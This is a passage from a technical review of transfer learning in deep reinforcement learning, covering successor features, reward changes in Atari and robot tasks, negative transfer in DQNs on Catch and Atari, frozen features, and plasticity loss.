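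Part of the warm-started agent's problem is that it doesn't explore. Updating every move in every cell once per round removes this factor by giving both agents identical experience. The agent whose values start at zero then prefers left in the starting cell after 2 rounds, while the warm-started agent needs 19. If the point had stayed at the right end, the warm-started agent would have needed none, since all its values would already be correct.

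In the corridor, relearning is slow with the new reward and immediate with the old one, so it passes the test for a tie to the old reward. But the agent is only a list of six numbers, with no features for recognising cells and no walking skill it could have kept. A DQN has layers that detect cars or bullets, and these may be useful under any reward. The new reward is also easy to find in the corridor. In a game like Freeway, where random play almost never scores, an old policy could still be a better start than none.

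### Storing the reward separately

A natural remedy is to keep the reward apart from everything else the agent has learned. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, did this by writing each reward as a list of features φ (phi), which describe what happened, multiplied by a list of weights w, which say how much each thing is worth:

r = φ · w

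In the corridor, two features are enough: one is 1 when the agent reaches the left end, and the other is 1 when it reaches the right end. The old weights are (0, 1) and the new ones (1, 0). The successor features ψ (psi) of an action are the discounted sum of the features the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a particular policy π:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ]

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

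When the reward changes, the agent can replace w and get new Q-values for every action at once. It can also learn w quickly, because predicting the immediate reward from its features is an ordinary supervised problem whose targets don't include the agent's own outdated predictions.

The old policy in the corridor was to go right from everywhere. Its successor features, and the values they yield after the weights are swapped, are:

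| Cell and move | Left end | Right end | Value with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2, right | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Start, left | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Start, right | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 4, left | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cell 4, right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent now correctly goes left from cell 2, but at the start both moves have a value of zero. The successor features for stepping left from the start are still based on the old policy, which turned round in cell 2, so the agent's predictions of its own behaviour are still out of date even though the outdated reward predictions are gone. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) describes these quantities more generally as a record of which states a given policy visits, discounted by how far off they are.

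The agent can fix this by relearning the successor features for its improved policy. After stepping left from the start, it now continues to the left end, so the features for that step become (0.9, 0) and the agent's preference at the start becomes correct too. Relearning takes more experience, and the correction spreads one cell at a time.

Barreto and colleagues' solution is to keep a library of policies. If the agent had once learned to always go left, it would also have successor features for that policy. It could evaluate both policies with the new weights and, in each cell, take the action with the highest value under either. It would then go left from every cell without further training. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes this as ordinary policy improvement that starts from a set of value functions instead of one.

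Barreto and colleagues proved that an agent choosing in this way does at least as well as every policy in its library, minus a penalty for errors in the values. If no value is off by more than ε, the penalty is at most 2ε / (1 − γ). With the usual Atari discount of 0.99, this is 200ε, so the guarantee can be weak when a neural network estimates the values. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the method also assumes the features can represent the new reward exactly. With only a feature for the right end, no weights could express a point at the left end.

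A plain DQN also multiplies features by weights in its last layer, but those weights turn the features directly into Q-values for a policy fitted to the old reward, rather than describing the reward itself. Replacing the last layer therefore removes the old Q-values without supplying new ones, and whether the remaining features still help must be tested experimentally.

### Moving the goal in a maze

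*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, which also tested frozen Rainbow features on Atari modes, reports the most extensive experiment of this kind. The researchers trained DQNs to reach a goal in a 15-by-15-cell maze. The agent saw a picture of the maze that showed its own position but not the goal. Moving the goal therefore changed only which cell gave the point and ended the episode, while the picture, walls and movements stayed the same.

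The researchers trained each network on one goal until it reached that goal within 100 steps in 100 consecutive episodes. They then froze its feature layers, added a new value network with random weights on top, and trained the new network on each of the 173 possible goals, including the original one. Doing this for 150 trained networks gave 25,950 combinations of network and goal. The baseline was a DQN trained from scratch on the same goal.

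The outcome depended heavily on the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input. Standard DQNs use ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Many ReLU networks learned faster than the baseline when the new goal was at or near the old one, but much more slowly when it was far away. For distant goals, some did nearly as badly as a value network with no learned features.

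This experiment comes close to testing whether the features are tied to the reward. The new value network started from random weights whether or not the goal had moved, so the difference can't come from old Q-values. Unfamiliarity with the far side of the maze is also an unlikely explanation, since every episode began in a random cell. Something in the features themselves seems to have suited the old goal.

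The researchers also tried a different activation function, FTA, which sorts each number into one of 20 bins and activates only the units for nearby bins. Almost all networks with these sparse features beat their baseline instead of tying with it, and did about as well on distant goals as on near ones. The FTA baseline was stronger than the ReLU one, so it was harder to beat. Larger ReLU networks with as many features as the FTA ones still did badly on distant goals, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is that each update to a sparse network changes fewer weights and disturbs less of what the network has learned about other places.

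Extra training tasks also helped ReLU networks. The most effective task was learning the values for five imaginary goals, placed in the corners and the centre, alongside those for the real goal. Features that serve all six goals are presumably less specialized for any one of them. Predicting the immediate reward generally did not help.

Halvagal and colleagues compared a DQN's features for different places in a labyrinth and found them especially similar for places that are equivalent with respect to the goal. This may explain why ReLU features fail when the goal moves. Their simplest illustration is a two-by-two grid with the goal in one corner. The two cells next to the goal are mirror images, each one step away, so an agent can treat them as a single case. If the goal moved into one of those cells, the other would be two steps from it. A DQN that had learned similar features for the two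 cells would first have to learn to tell them apart, which frozen layers can't do.

This is only a guess about the maze results, because Halvagal and colleagues did not move the goal. But they found that the similarities appear before the agent's performance peaks, which suggests that stopping training early, as in the maze study, would not prevent them.

An important limit of the maze results is that the features were frozen, whereas fine-tuning lets the whole network change. A ReLU network with poor features for a distant goal might still overtake the baseline if further training could adjust them. The experiment shows that features can become specialized to a reward, but it doesn't measure how long a fine-tuned DQN would take to undo this.

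### Reversing a robot's reward

Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, included a fine-tuned agent. They reversed the sign of the reward for simulated robots that are normally rewarded for moving forwards. Their own method first trains an encoder on 100,000 samples of random movement, without using any reward. The encoder has to produce features from which other networks can predict the robot's next state and work out which action it took. An actor-critic agent then learns the task using the frozen features.

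They compared this with two versions of A3C, the actor-critic method from the altered Breakout and Pong experiments, one fine-tuned from the original task and the other trained from scratch. The table also includes a test in which they kept the reward but made the robot's joints denser and more strongly damped. All scores use the original reward, so lower is better where the reward is reversed and higher is better elsewhere.

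| Robot and change | Separated model | A3C, fine-tuned | A3C, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, reward reversed | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant, reward reversed | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |
| Swimmer, joints changed | 66.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Ant, joints changed | 793 | 50 | 35.2 |

With the reversed reward, fine-tuning did slightly worse than training from scratch on Swimmer and slightly better on Ant. The Swimmer result resembles the corridor result. A3C scored 55.4 on the original task, so the fine-tuned agent had evidently unlearned most of its forward swimming but had not learned to swim backwards. A gap of five points on one robot is weak evidence of negative transfer, especially as Zhang and colleagues report no spread for these scores.

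The separated model's lead is much larger, but it is probably weak evidence of how closely an agent's skill is tied to its reward. On the original Ant task, the separated model already scored 508 and A3C only 24.3, so the fine-tuned A3C agent had hardly any walking skill that a reversed reward could have spoiled.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an encoder only to compress and reconstruct the robot's state, without any reward. It led to a score of just 37.5 on the original Ant task, so keeping the reward out of the features was not enough for a high score, either. Most of the difference in score came from features that captured how the robot moves.

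The reversed reward encourages walking backwards, but it also encourages forceful actions and contact with the ground, because the original reward penalizes both. Some of the score of −908 may therefore come from thrashing about.

### Rescaling the reward in Pong

For Atari itself, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, changed the reward in Pong so that it depends on where the ball hits the paddle. Let d be the distance from the point of contact to the centre of the paddle, and L half the paddle's length. They used two formulas:

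linear: r = αd / L

non-linear: r = αL / (d + 3L)

The linear formula gives no reward for a hit in the centre and α for one at the very edge. The non-linear formula gives α/3 in the centre and α/4 at the edge, so it slightly favours safe hits. Switching formulas would change how an agent should play, but Huang and colleagues kept the two in separate groups. Within each group, the agents trained on seven values of α, and the target had the same formula with another value.

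Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If all the reward comes from the formula, the best policy is therefore the same for every α. But if losing a point gives a reward of −1 regardless of α, changing α slightly shifts the balance between scoring and defending.

All the agents used double DQN. The table gives their scores when they had 50 samples from the target, next to those of an agent trained entirely on the target.

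| Target | One fixed model | Progressive networks | AdaRL | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, α = 0.5 | 3.19 | 4.95 | 5.81 | 7.98 |
| Linear, α = 0.9 | 5.19 | 5.89 | 6.12 | 9.61 |
| Non-linear, α = 4 | 2.85 | 5.31 | 5.84 | 7.62 |
| Non-linear, α = 1 | 21.73 | 27.19 | 29.92 | 41.36 |

AdaRL estimates a small set of numbers that describe how the target differs and feeds them to a policy it has already learned, with no further policy training. The closest baseline to fine-tuning is the progressive network, which builds on frozen old networks and was also used in the earlier Pong experiments. It reached 61% to 70% of the score of the agent trained on the target. When Huang and colleagues instead changed the picture's colours, size, noise or rotation, it reached 48% to 75%. These experiments therefore do not suggest that a new reward is harder to adapt to than a new picture.

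These results don't show whether any of this was negative transfer, because no agent was trained from scratch on the same small amount of target data. In two of the four cases, the "fixed model", trained on all the sources together, scored less than half as much as the agent trained on the target. The best policy had changed little or not at all, so something other than the reward must have held the fixed model back. The non-linear scores also look wrong as labelled, because the same play should earn four times as much with α = 4 as with α = 1, but the agent trained on the target scored less than a fifth as much.

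Rescaling the reward can hurt an agent while it is still relearning. In the original corridor, going right is still best everywhere if the reward at the right end is cut from 1 to 0.5. But each time the warm-started agent collects the smaller reward, its estimate of the value of stepping right from cell 4 falls, reaching 0.795 after five games. Its estimate for stepping left is still 0.81, because it has had no occasion to correct it. In the sixth game, the agent therefore steps left from cell 4 instead of collecting the reward immediately. A larger reward would not cause this detour, because it would raise the value of the moves the agent already makes.

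### What reward clipping hides

A DQN on Atari usually avoids this problem because, with clipped rewards, it receives 1 for any gain in points and −1 for any loss. A change in the game's scoring may therefore leave the rewards it receives unchanged.

| Change in the game's scoring | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point target becomes worth 30 points | 1 | 1 |
| A target stops earning points | 1 | 0 |
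| A harmless event starts to cost points | 0 | −1 |
| A target that earned points now costs them | 1 | −1 |

The change in the first row leaves the agent's training exactly the same, though it can triple the reported score. If an experimenter changed only point values and a DQN relearned slowly, the new reward could not be the cause, because the agent never received it. The other changes do alter the reward the agent receives, as would reversing the sign of every reward or adding a reward for rescuing divers, like the one written for Seaquest in HackAtari.

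Clipping can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can hit a 7-point brick in 20 decisions or a 1-point brick in 10, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unclipped values are 7 × 0.99²⁰ = 5.73 and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, so the agent should go for the 7-point brick. Clipping makes both rewards 1, which changes the values to 0.82 and 0.90, so the agent goes for the 1-point brick. A clipped DQN learns to score often and soon. If its skill depends on a reward at all, it depends on the clipped one, which many Atari variants share even where their point values differ.

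### Does a new mode change the reward?

In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a large image network on 10 million recorded transitions from 50 Atari games, with various objectives. Some objectives used only single images or video, others also used the player's actions, and a third group used the rewards as well, for instance by learning Q-values from the recordings. They then froze the main part of the network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained those layers on a game with either 50,000 frames of expert play or 50,000 steps of the agent's own play.

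Networks that had learned from rewards did best on the games from the first training. They did worse than networks that had learned from video or from actions on ten other games of familiar types, such as shooting and tracking games. Kim and colleagues suggest that what a network learns from one reward helps little under another, for example when a new game penalises missed shots. This is plausible, but the new games also had different pictures and rules, so the change in reward may not explain the result.

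Kim and colleagues also tried new modes of 21 of the original games, including Freeway, HERO, Breakout and Space Invaders. The networks that had learned from rewards did best, as they had on the unchanged games. They conclude that changing the mode hardly changes the reward.

The conclusion is probably correct for several of these games, since Freeway and HERO award points for the same things in every mode, according to their instructions. But the ranking is weak evidence for it. Changing the mode also preserves most of the picture and most of the game's behaviour, and either could explain why these networks kept their lead. The inference further assumes that features learned from one reward transfer poorly when the reward changes. That claim is the one in dispute, so using the mode results to support it would be circular.

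## Transfer back to the same game

After finding mostly negative transfer between Atari games, Sabatelli and Geurts tested whether retraining itself slows a DQN down. They took networks that had mastered a simple ball-catching game and retrained them on the same game. Networks given a new head and fine-tuned in every layer ended up playing worse than ones trained from scratch.

### Transfers between Atari games

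The Atari experiments used double DQN and DQV. A DQV agent has a second network that estimates V(s), the value of state s, and trains its Q-values towards r + γV(s′) instead of using the best Q-value in the next state. For each algorithm, Sabatelli and Geurts trained agents on ten games, reset each network's head to random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on each of the other nine games. The table covers the eight games that both algorithms played, with nine sources for each target.

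| Target | DQV: positive ratios | DQV: range | Double DQN: positive ratios | Double DQN: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0 of 9 | −1 to −0.123 | 0 of 9 | −0.466 to −0.046 |
| Boxing | 1 of 9 | −0.893 to 0.024 | 6 of 9 | −1.179 to 0.245 |
| Crazy Climber | 1 of 9 | −1 to 0.037 | 0 of 9 | −1 to −0.064 |
| Enduro | 0 of 9 | −0.852 to −0.033 | 3 of 9 | −0.085 to 0.014 |
| Fishing Derby | 9 of 9 | 0.190 to 0.726 | 5 of 9 | −0.267 to 0.039 |
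| James Bond | 7 of 9 | −0.410 to 0.973 | 3 of 9 | −0.235 to 0.071 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4 of 9 | −0.184 to 0.218 | 1 of 9 | −0.039 to 0.001 |
| Pong | 0 of 9 | −3.083 to −0.466 | 3 of 9 | −3.013 to 0.936 |

The area ratio is negative for 117 of the 180 pairs. With double DQN, 53 of the 90 ratios lie within 0.1 of zero, so reuse usually made little difference. DQV did worse, with nine ratios between −0.997 and −1 in games without negative scores, which means the reused network scored almost nothing.

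Two of those failures were in Crazy Climber. *Contributions to Deep Transfer Learning* (Sabatelli, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes this study, reports that random play earns about 10,800 points in that game. The two reused networks must have settled on a policy much worse than random. DQV agents start training by making random moves only half the time, while double DQN agents start with only random moves (ε = 1). If the same schedules applied after transfer, DQV agents had less chance of moving away from a bad policy.

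Similar games did not transfer better. Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist both take place in mazes, but the DQV ratio was −0.985 from Ms. Pac-Man to Bank Heist and −0.089 in the other direction. Transfer was often asymmetric. A DQV network trained on Bank Heist nearly doubled the area on James Bond, with a ratio of 0.973, while a network trained on James Bond did slightly worse than an untrained one on Bank Heist (−0.123). Most sources helped on James Bond and none helped on Bank Heist, so much of the asymmetry may come from the target game rather than from how the two games are related.

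#### Negative scores in Pong and Fishing Derby

The from-scratch area in Pong was probably positive, so its extreme ratios have the right sign. Sabatelli reports an average of −20.7 for random play and 21 for a fully trained DQV agent. Suppose the network from Fishing Derby never improved on random play. A ratio of −3.083 then implies that the from-scratch agent averaged about 9.9 over its training:

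(−20.7 − 9.9) / 9.9 ≈ −3.09

That is a plausible average for an agent whose score climbs from −20.7 to 21. The same calculation for double DQN's lowest ratio gives a from-scratch average of about 10.3. Double DQN's highest ratio, 0.936, then gives a warm-started average of 19.9, just below the maximum of 21. Pong is therefore very likely a real case of negative transfer.

In Fishing Derby, random play averages −91.7 and a trained DQV agent averages 1.12, so the from-scratch area is almost certainly negative. By the formula as printed, DQV's positive ratios therefore mean that reuse hurt. The two highest ratios, 0.726 and 0.725, are nearly identical, which would fit two agents whose scores stayed near the minimum throughout training.

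However, Sabatelli and Geurts may have corrected for the sign without saying so. Mueller's bachelor's thesis, *Transfer of Experience Replay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Sabatelli supervised, uses the same formula for Acrobot, a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm and every score is negative. Mueller describes a sudden deterioration in one reused network and reports a ratio of −0.58 for it. The uncorrected formula would have given a positive ratio. If Sabatelli and Geurts made the same correction, the gains in Fishing Derby are real.

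### Four versions of Catch

To find out why transfer failed, Sabatelli and Geurts used Catch, a game that a DQN can learn in a few hours. The agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a 21-by-21 grid to catch a ball falling from the top. It earns 1 point for a catch and nothing for a miss, and the episode ends either way.

The paddle is five cells wide in the basic version and two in the second. The third version surrounds the ball and paddle with random noise. The fourth turns the picture upside down, so the ball appears to rise. Only the small paddle changes how the game behaves, and the reward is the same in all four. Trained from scratch, a DQN learned to catch about 90% of the balls with the small paddle and nearly all in the other versions.

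Sabatelli and Geurts expected transfer to work well between such similar games, or at least from the harder versions. They again replaced the head before each transfer. The columns below show the area ratio for each target.

| Source and training | Basic | Small paddle | Noisy | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, all layers fine-tuned | – | −0.026 | −0.486 | −0.479 |
| Small paddle, all layers fine-tuned | −0.160 | – | −0.121 | −0.248 |
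| Noisy, all layers fine-tuned | −0.406 | −0.313 | – | −0.465 |
| Mirrored, all layers fine-tuned | −0.016 | −0.240 | −0.179 | – |
| Same game, all layers fine-tuned | 0.017 | −0.218 | 0.393 | −0.236 |
| Same game, only the new head trained | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.674 | 0.059 |

All twelve transfers between versions have negative ratios, though two are nearly zero. Scores in Catch cannot be negative, so the signs of these ratios are reliable. The network trained on the small-paddle game at first learned the basic game faster than an untrained one, but its performance then deteriorated.

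The fifth row is the control that the Atari studies lacked. The game did not change, so a new reward cannot have caused the harm. If the old features had specialised for the old reward, that should have helped, because the reward was the same.

The ratios make the final scores look better than they were. After fine-tuning on their own game, the networks caught about 95% of the balls in the basic version and 80% in the noisy one. The ratio for the noisy version is still high because these networks learned faster early on. In the small-paddle and mirrored versions, results varied widely between runs.

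The control also changes how we should read the other transfers. On the mirrored game, the network from the small-paddle game had a ratio of −0.248, but the mirrored game's own network had −0.236, so the first result can't be attributed simply to the change of game. On the small-paddle game, the basic game's network even did better than the game's own network. The change of game clearly mattered on the noisy version, where the three networks from other games had negative ratios and the noisy version's own network had a positive one.

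### Trained features and a random head

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the old layers could change. When Sabatelli and Geurts froze those layers and trained only the new head, the agent learned to play almost immediately in all four versions. The old features were evidently still good enough for the game, and something during fine-tuning damaged them.

Sabatelli and Geurts think the cause is a mismatch between trained features and a randomly initialized head. A DQN has to learn both features and the weights that turn them into Q-values, and the two have to suit each other. They suggest that the pretrained layers and the new head never reach a workable balance.

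They don't spell out the steps, but a single feature shows how a random head could do damage. Let f be the feature's value, and let w be its weight in the head for some action, so that Q = wf. A training update with step size α and error δ changes both:

w ← w + αδf

f ← f + αδw

Suppose a feature f is 1 when the ball is to the right of the paddle, and the correct Q-value for moving right is 0.9. The new, randomly initialised head happens to give f a weight of −0.3, so the Q-value is −0.3 and the error is 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the update correctly raises the weight to −0.18, but it also shrinks f to 0.964. It weakens a useful feature because the new head gives that feature a weight with the wrong sign. Strictly, the network updates the weights that produce f, not f itself, but the effect is similar.

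With one feature, this does little harm. The weight turns positive after three updates, when the feature has fallen to 0.94, and the feature then grows again. In a real network, the same layers handle every screen and every action, and the random weights in the head push those layers in different directions. The damage could be greater there, but the example doesn't show that it would last.

A random head cannot explain the poor transfer by itself, because image classifiers also start a new task with one. Sabatelli's thesis reports that when image classifiers moved from photographs to artworks, fine-tuning the whole network worked better than freezing it. He suggests that classifiers transfer better because they only have to extract features, while a DQN must also estimate values.

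The training targets may be the more important difference, because a classifier's are fixed. In Catch, the ball takes about 20 steps to fall, and only the last step has a target that comes entirely from the reward. The other targets include the network's own predictions, which initially come from the random head. Spoiled features would then lead to worse targets, which could spoil the features further. This feedback would explain why a mismatch does more harm in a DQN, though the experiments didn't isolate its effect.

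#### The hybrid network

To test their account, Sabatelli and Geurts built a hybrid from two networks that had already been through self-transfer. They took the head from the network in which only the head had been trained, and the other layers from the network that had been fully fine-tuned. When they trained the hybrid on the same game again, its score rose at first, then fell, and finally improved steadily. They attribute the rise to the good head, the fall to the poor features, and the recovery to the two parts adapting to each other.

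The result shows that layers from the failed runs could still learn, which is some evidence against a permanent loss of that ability. It is weaker evidence that the mismatch caused the original failure, because the hybrid's head had learned to work with different features and the disruption came from this new mismatch.

A better test would first train the new head on the frozen features, then fine-tune all the layers from that working network. If the score stayed high, the earlier failure would probably have come from starting with a random head. If the score fell, the problem would lie in retraining the old layers, even with a suitable head.

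### Keeping the old head

The Catch experiments measure only whether the old features help. Farebrother and colleagues kept the head in their main experiments, so they also tested the old Q-values, and a random head cannot explain their agent's early drop in Breakout.

*Outperforming the Baseline*, Matic's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, contains the closest test of self-transfer with the old head. Matic used a parallelized Q-network (PQN), which plays 128 copies of a game at once and has no replay buffer or target network. To check that the code loaded weights correctly, Matic took a network trained on Pong, kept its head, and trained it on Pong again. Training restarted with ε at 1, but in tests without random moves the network returned to its old score almost as soon as the first games finished.

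Zaharia's *Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, another Groningen bachelor's thesis, reports the same check on a miniature version of Asterix, and the reloaded network again reproduced its original performance. Restarting exploration on the same game therefore doesn't always ruin a network that keeps its output head. However, each thesis ran the check on only one game, to test its software. PQN also normalises the signals in each layer, which may make retraining more stable than in the DQN that played Catch.

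#### What else restarted

Sabatelli and Geurts describe the exploration schedule and replay buffer for training from scratch, but they do not report whether these restarted for a reused network. They also do not report whether the optimizer, which sets the size of each update, kept its record of earlier training. Any of these could have affected the results. From-scratch training on Catch began once the buffer held 5,000 experiences, or about 250 falling balls. If a reused network started the same way, its first updates would have used a small sample of mostly random play.

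The Atari experiments used the RMSprop optimizer, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With the settings Sabatelli and Geurts list, the first updates can be about 4.5 times their normal size if that average starts at zero. If they used the same settings on Catch, the old layers would have received the largest updates when the head was least reliable.

None of these restarts can explain the harm alone, because the networks with frozen layers presumably went through the same restarts and learned well. A restart could still have been harmful in combination with layers that were free to change.

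A little evidence on the missing replay data comes from Mueller, who moved small networks between two versions of CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with and without data from the trained agent. Reused weights improved learning in both directions for all three algorithms tested, including a DQN, and adding the old data made no clear difference. But these networks received exact measurements of the pole and cart, so they did not have to learn to interpret images.

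#### Reusing all the weights between games

Matic also transferred networks between different Atari games. The head stayed in place when both games had the same number of actions, and otherwise the network got a new one. These are average training scores over five runs:

| Source → target | Head | From scratch, 2M steps | Warm start, 2M | From scratch, 10M | Warm start, 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
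| Breakout → Pong | New | 14.5 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Pong → Breakout | New | 45.7 | 111.9 | 289.7 | 332.1 |
| Demon Attack → Space Invaders | Kept | 460.7 | 560.0 | 1,089.7 | 1,532.2 |
| Space Invaders → Demon Attack | Kept | 845.8 | 1,857.9 | 12,048.2 | 13,094.0 |
| Pong → Wizard of Wor | New | 907.2 | 1,640.0 | 3,424.8 | 4,364.3 |

The warm start was faster in every pair, including the three with a new head. A random head on pretrained layers therefore doesn't always cause negative transfer, even when every layer can change. The advantage is less consistent in tests without random moves. In Demon Attack, for example, the warm-started agents finished at 12,334 and those trained from scratch at 12,842, with large differences between runs.

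Matic suggests that PQN transfers well because it has no replay buffer or target network. Lacking them cannot be enough to ensure good transfer, because Zaharia found that reusing weights consistently slowed PQN down on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid. Zaharia's test was harsher, though, because most of the game pairs needed a new input layer as well as a new head, which left a single layer of old weights between two random ones.

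### Catch with rarer rewards

Sabatelli and Geurts did find one version of Catch on which a pretrained network outperformed one trained from scratch. In this version, the agent earns a point only when it catches five balls in a row. The network trained from scratch never improved, while the one pretrained on the basic game learned to play.

The five-cell paddle covers 5 of the 21 columns. If a random player catches a ball with that probability, it catches five in a row about once in 1,300 attempts:

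(5/21)⁵ ≈ 0.00077

An agent trained from scratch almost never sees a reward, much as in the busier versions of Freeway. An agent that has useful features or a tendency to follow the ball from earlier training needs only a few lucky streaks to start learning.

This is also the only Catch experiment that changed the reward. The reused network did better than an untrained one with the new reward, but in most of the games that kept the old reward, it did no better than an untrained one or did worse. We would expect the opposite if its skill were tied to the old reward. However, the test is easy because catching every ball is still the best way to play. Rewarding the network for dodging the ball would be a much harder test.

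Sabatelli and Geurts conclude that positive transfer depends on properties of the target game rather than on the features a network has learned. Rare rewards can clearly make the difference, but the sign of the ratios is uncertain in Fishing Derby, their other main example. James Bond doesn't fit the conclusion well, because seven of nine sources helped with DQV and only three with double DQN on the same game. The experiment also doesn't rule out a contribution from the features, since it compares a network that has them with one that doesn't.

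### Frozen features in Berzerk, Krull and River Raid

An earlier Atari experiment shows that freezing features, which worked very well on Catch, is not a general remedy. In *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) trained Rainbow agents on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four of each network's five layers, gave the rest random weights, and either froze the copied layers or fine-tuned them. They tested every combination of source and target game, including each game with itself, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 111 runs including the original training.

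When four layers come from the same game, only the output layer starts over, as in Catch. The results varied greatly between games:

| Game | Own first four layers, frozen | Own first four layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | No better than from scratch | Little difference |
| Krull | Faster and higher final score | Much faster and higher final score |
| River Raid | No useful policy | Slower and lower final score than from scratch |

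The failure in River Raid is surprising because the original network had played the game well with exactly these features, so its old output weights would have restored its skill. Training the new output layer never produced equally good weights. With only two layers copied and frozen, the layers learned on River Raid itself led to worse play than those learned on either of the other games.

Training all the layers generally worked better than freezing the copied ones, the reverse of the result on Catch. When the copied layers could change, performance on Krull improved with every source. Tyo and Lipton are less consistent about River Raid. They count negative transfer in only two of six fine-tuned cases, but they also write that the agent trained from scratch learned faster and finished higher than all the fine-tuned agents. With three runs per setup, the smaller differences may be due to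 chance.

Catch may be much easier than River Raid to learn with a new head. Each episode lasts about 20 steps, and an agent moving at random soon sees the ball and paddle in most positions. In River Raid, an agent has to stay alive to see much of the river. The old features also only had to represent the Q-values of a skilled player. An agent with a new head starts out playing badly, so its correct Q-values are different, and the frozen features may be unable to represent them. The agent could then get stuck before it plays well enough for the old features to be useful.

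This would not explain why freezing only two layers also worked badly, since the three new layers above them could learn whatever the task required. Tyo and Lipton mention a finding from image networks that may explain it. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and separating them can make a network hard to retrain. This resembles the mismatch Sabatelli and Geurts propose, but it could occur between any two neighbouring layers, and freezing one of them would not necessarily fix it.

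Frozen Rainbow features helped in the 2022 study of new modes of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, so the failure in River Raid isn't typical of Rainbow. An experimenter who plans to change a game's reward therefore cannot rely on an unchanged-reward control from another game or another way of reusing the network. In River Raid, a network with frozen layers failed even under the original reward and would have failed under any new one.

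## Lost plasticity and forgetting during continued training

A DQN can relearn slowly even when the reward stays the same, as the self-transfer experiments on Catch showed. Continued training could cause this in at least three ways. The network may lose plasticity, which makes it worse at learning anything new. It may forget part of a skill before it reaches the situations that require that skill. It may also start from Q-values that reflect how it used to play rather than how it should play now.

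### Plasticity loss without a new game or reward

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, demonstrated plasticity loss in a simple setting. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected screens and calculated the discounted reward the policy went on to earn from each one. They then trained a separate network to predict these totals, one policy after another.

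A network that started from random weights for each policy learned every set of predictions, but one that kept its weights took longer and longer to learn each new set. The game and its scoring never changed, so earlier training on a different reward cannot explain the slowdown.

Plasticity loss also occurs in tasks without rewards. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a 2023 preprint, describes severe plasticity loss in networks that learned thousands of image-classification tasks in sequence. The later journal article, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), reports that standard methods eventually learned no better than a shallow network.

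### A repeating cycle of Atari games

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in agents that move between games. A Rainbow agent played five Atari games in a fixed order, for 20 million frames each, and then started again with the first. It kept its weights and its replay buffer at every switch. They compared its learning curve on each game with that of a new agent during its first 20 million frames.

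Rainbow learned fairly well on its first visit to a game. On later visits to most of the games, it learned more slowly and ended with lower scores, and eventually it stopped improving. Abbas and colleagues saw a similar decline with ten games, and with visits of 10 million or 50 million frames. A DQN also declined in the ten-game cycle. The five-game curves average five runs, and the researchers present them as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

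They also cycled Rainbow through modes of a single game:

| Game | Modes in the cycle | Performance on repeated visits |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10 | Clear decline, worst in modes 4, 8, 20 and 36 |
| Freeway | 8 | Faster recovery and higher scores than on earlier visits |
| Space Invaders | 10 | No decline except in one mode |

In the four Breakout modes with the worst results, the player can either steer the ball after a bounce or catch and release it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that results were worst in these modes because they change the game's behaviour most. Steering or catching the ball does not itself change which bricks earn points, so a tie to the old reward would not lead us to expect the worst results in these modes.

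This is weaker evidence about a single warm start. A DQN that moves once from default Breakout to another mode is like Rainbow early in its first cycle, before the repeated visits when its performance declined. Long training on one game also doesn't always cause this kind of damage, since nearly all the transfers in the study of 72 variants succeeded after 200 million frames of training on the source.

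#### Inactive units and shrinking gradients

Abbas and colleagues examined the network each time it returned to the game Alien. On the tenth visit, at least 900 million frames into training, its weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, compared with 75% for a network that had played the same amount of Alien without interruption. The uninterrupted network had less left to correct because its error was falling, but the cycling network's error had grown, so its weights should have been changing more.

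Rainbow's weights barely moved because the gradients had shrunk almost to zero. Suppose one of its ReLU units receives an input of 1 through a weight of −0.2. The unit's total input is −0.2, so it outputs 0. A slightly larger or smaller weight would still produce 0, so the gradient for that weight is zero, however large the network's error is. The unit can recover only if other game screens or changes in earlier layers make its total input positive.

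Abbas and colleagues found that the share of active units in the layers after the convolutional ones fell to less than 1%. The convolutional units stayed active, but their gradients pass back through those later layers, so they also had little to learn from.

The researchers then replaced ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For an input of −0.2, the two outputs are 0 and 0.2, and the second still passes a gradient back. With CReLU, about half the activations stayed above zero, and the agent matched or exceeded its earlier performance when it returned to each of the five games and ten Breakout modes.

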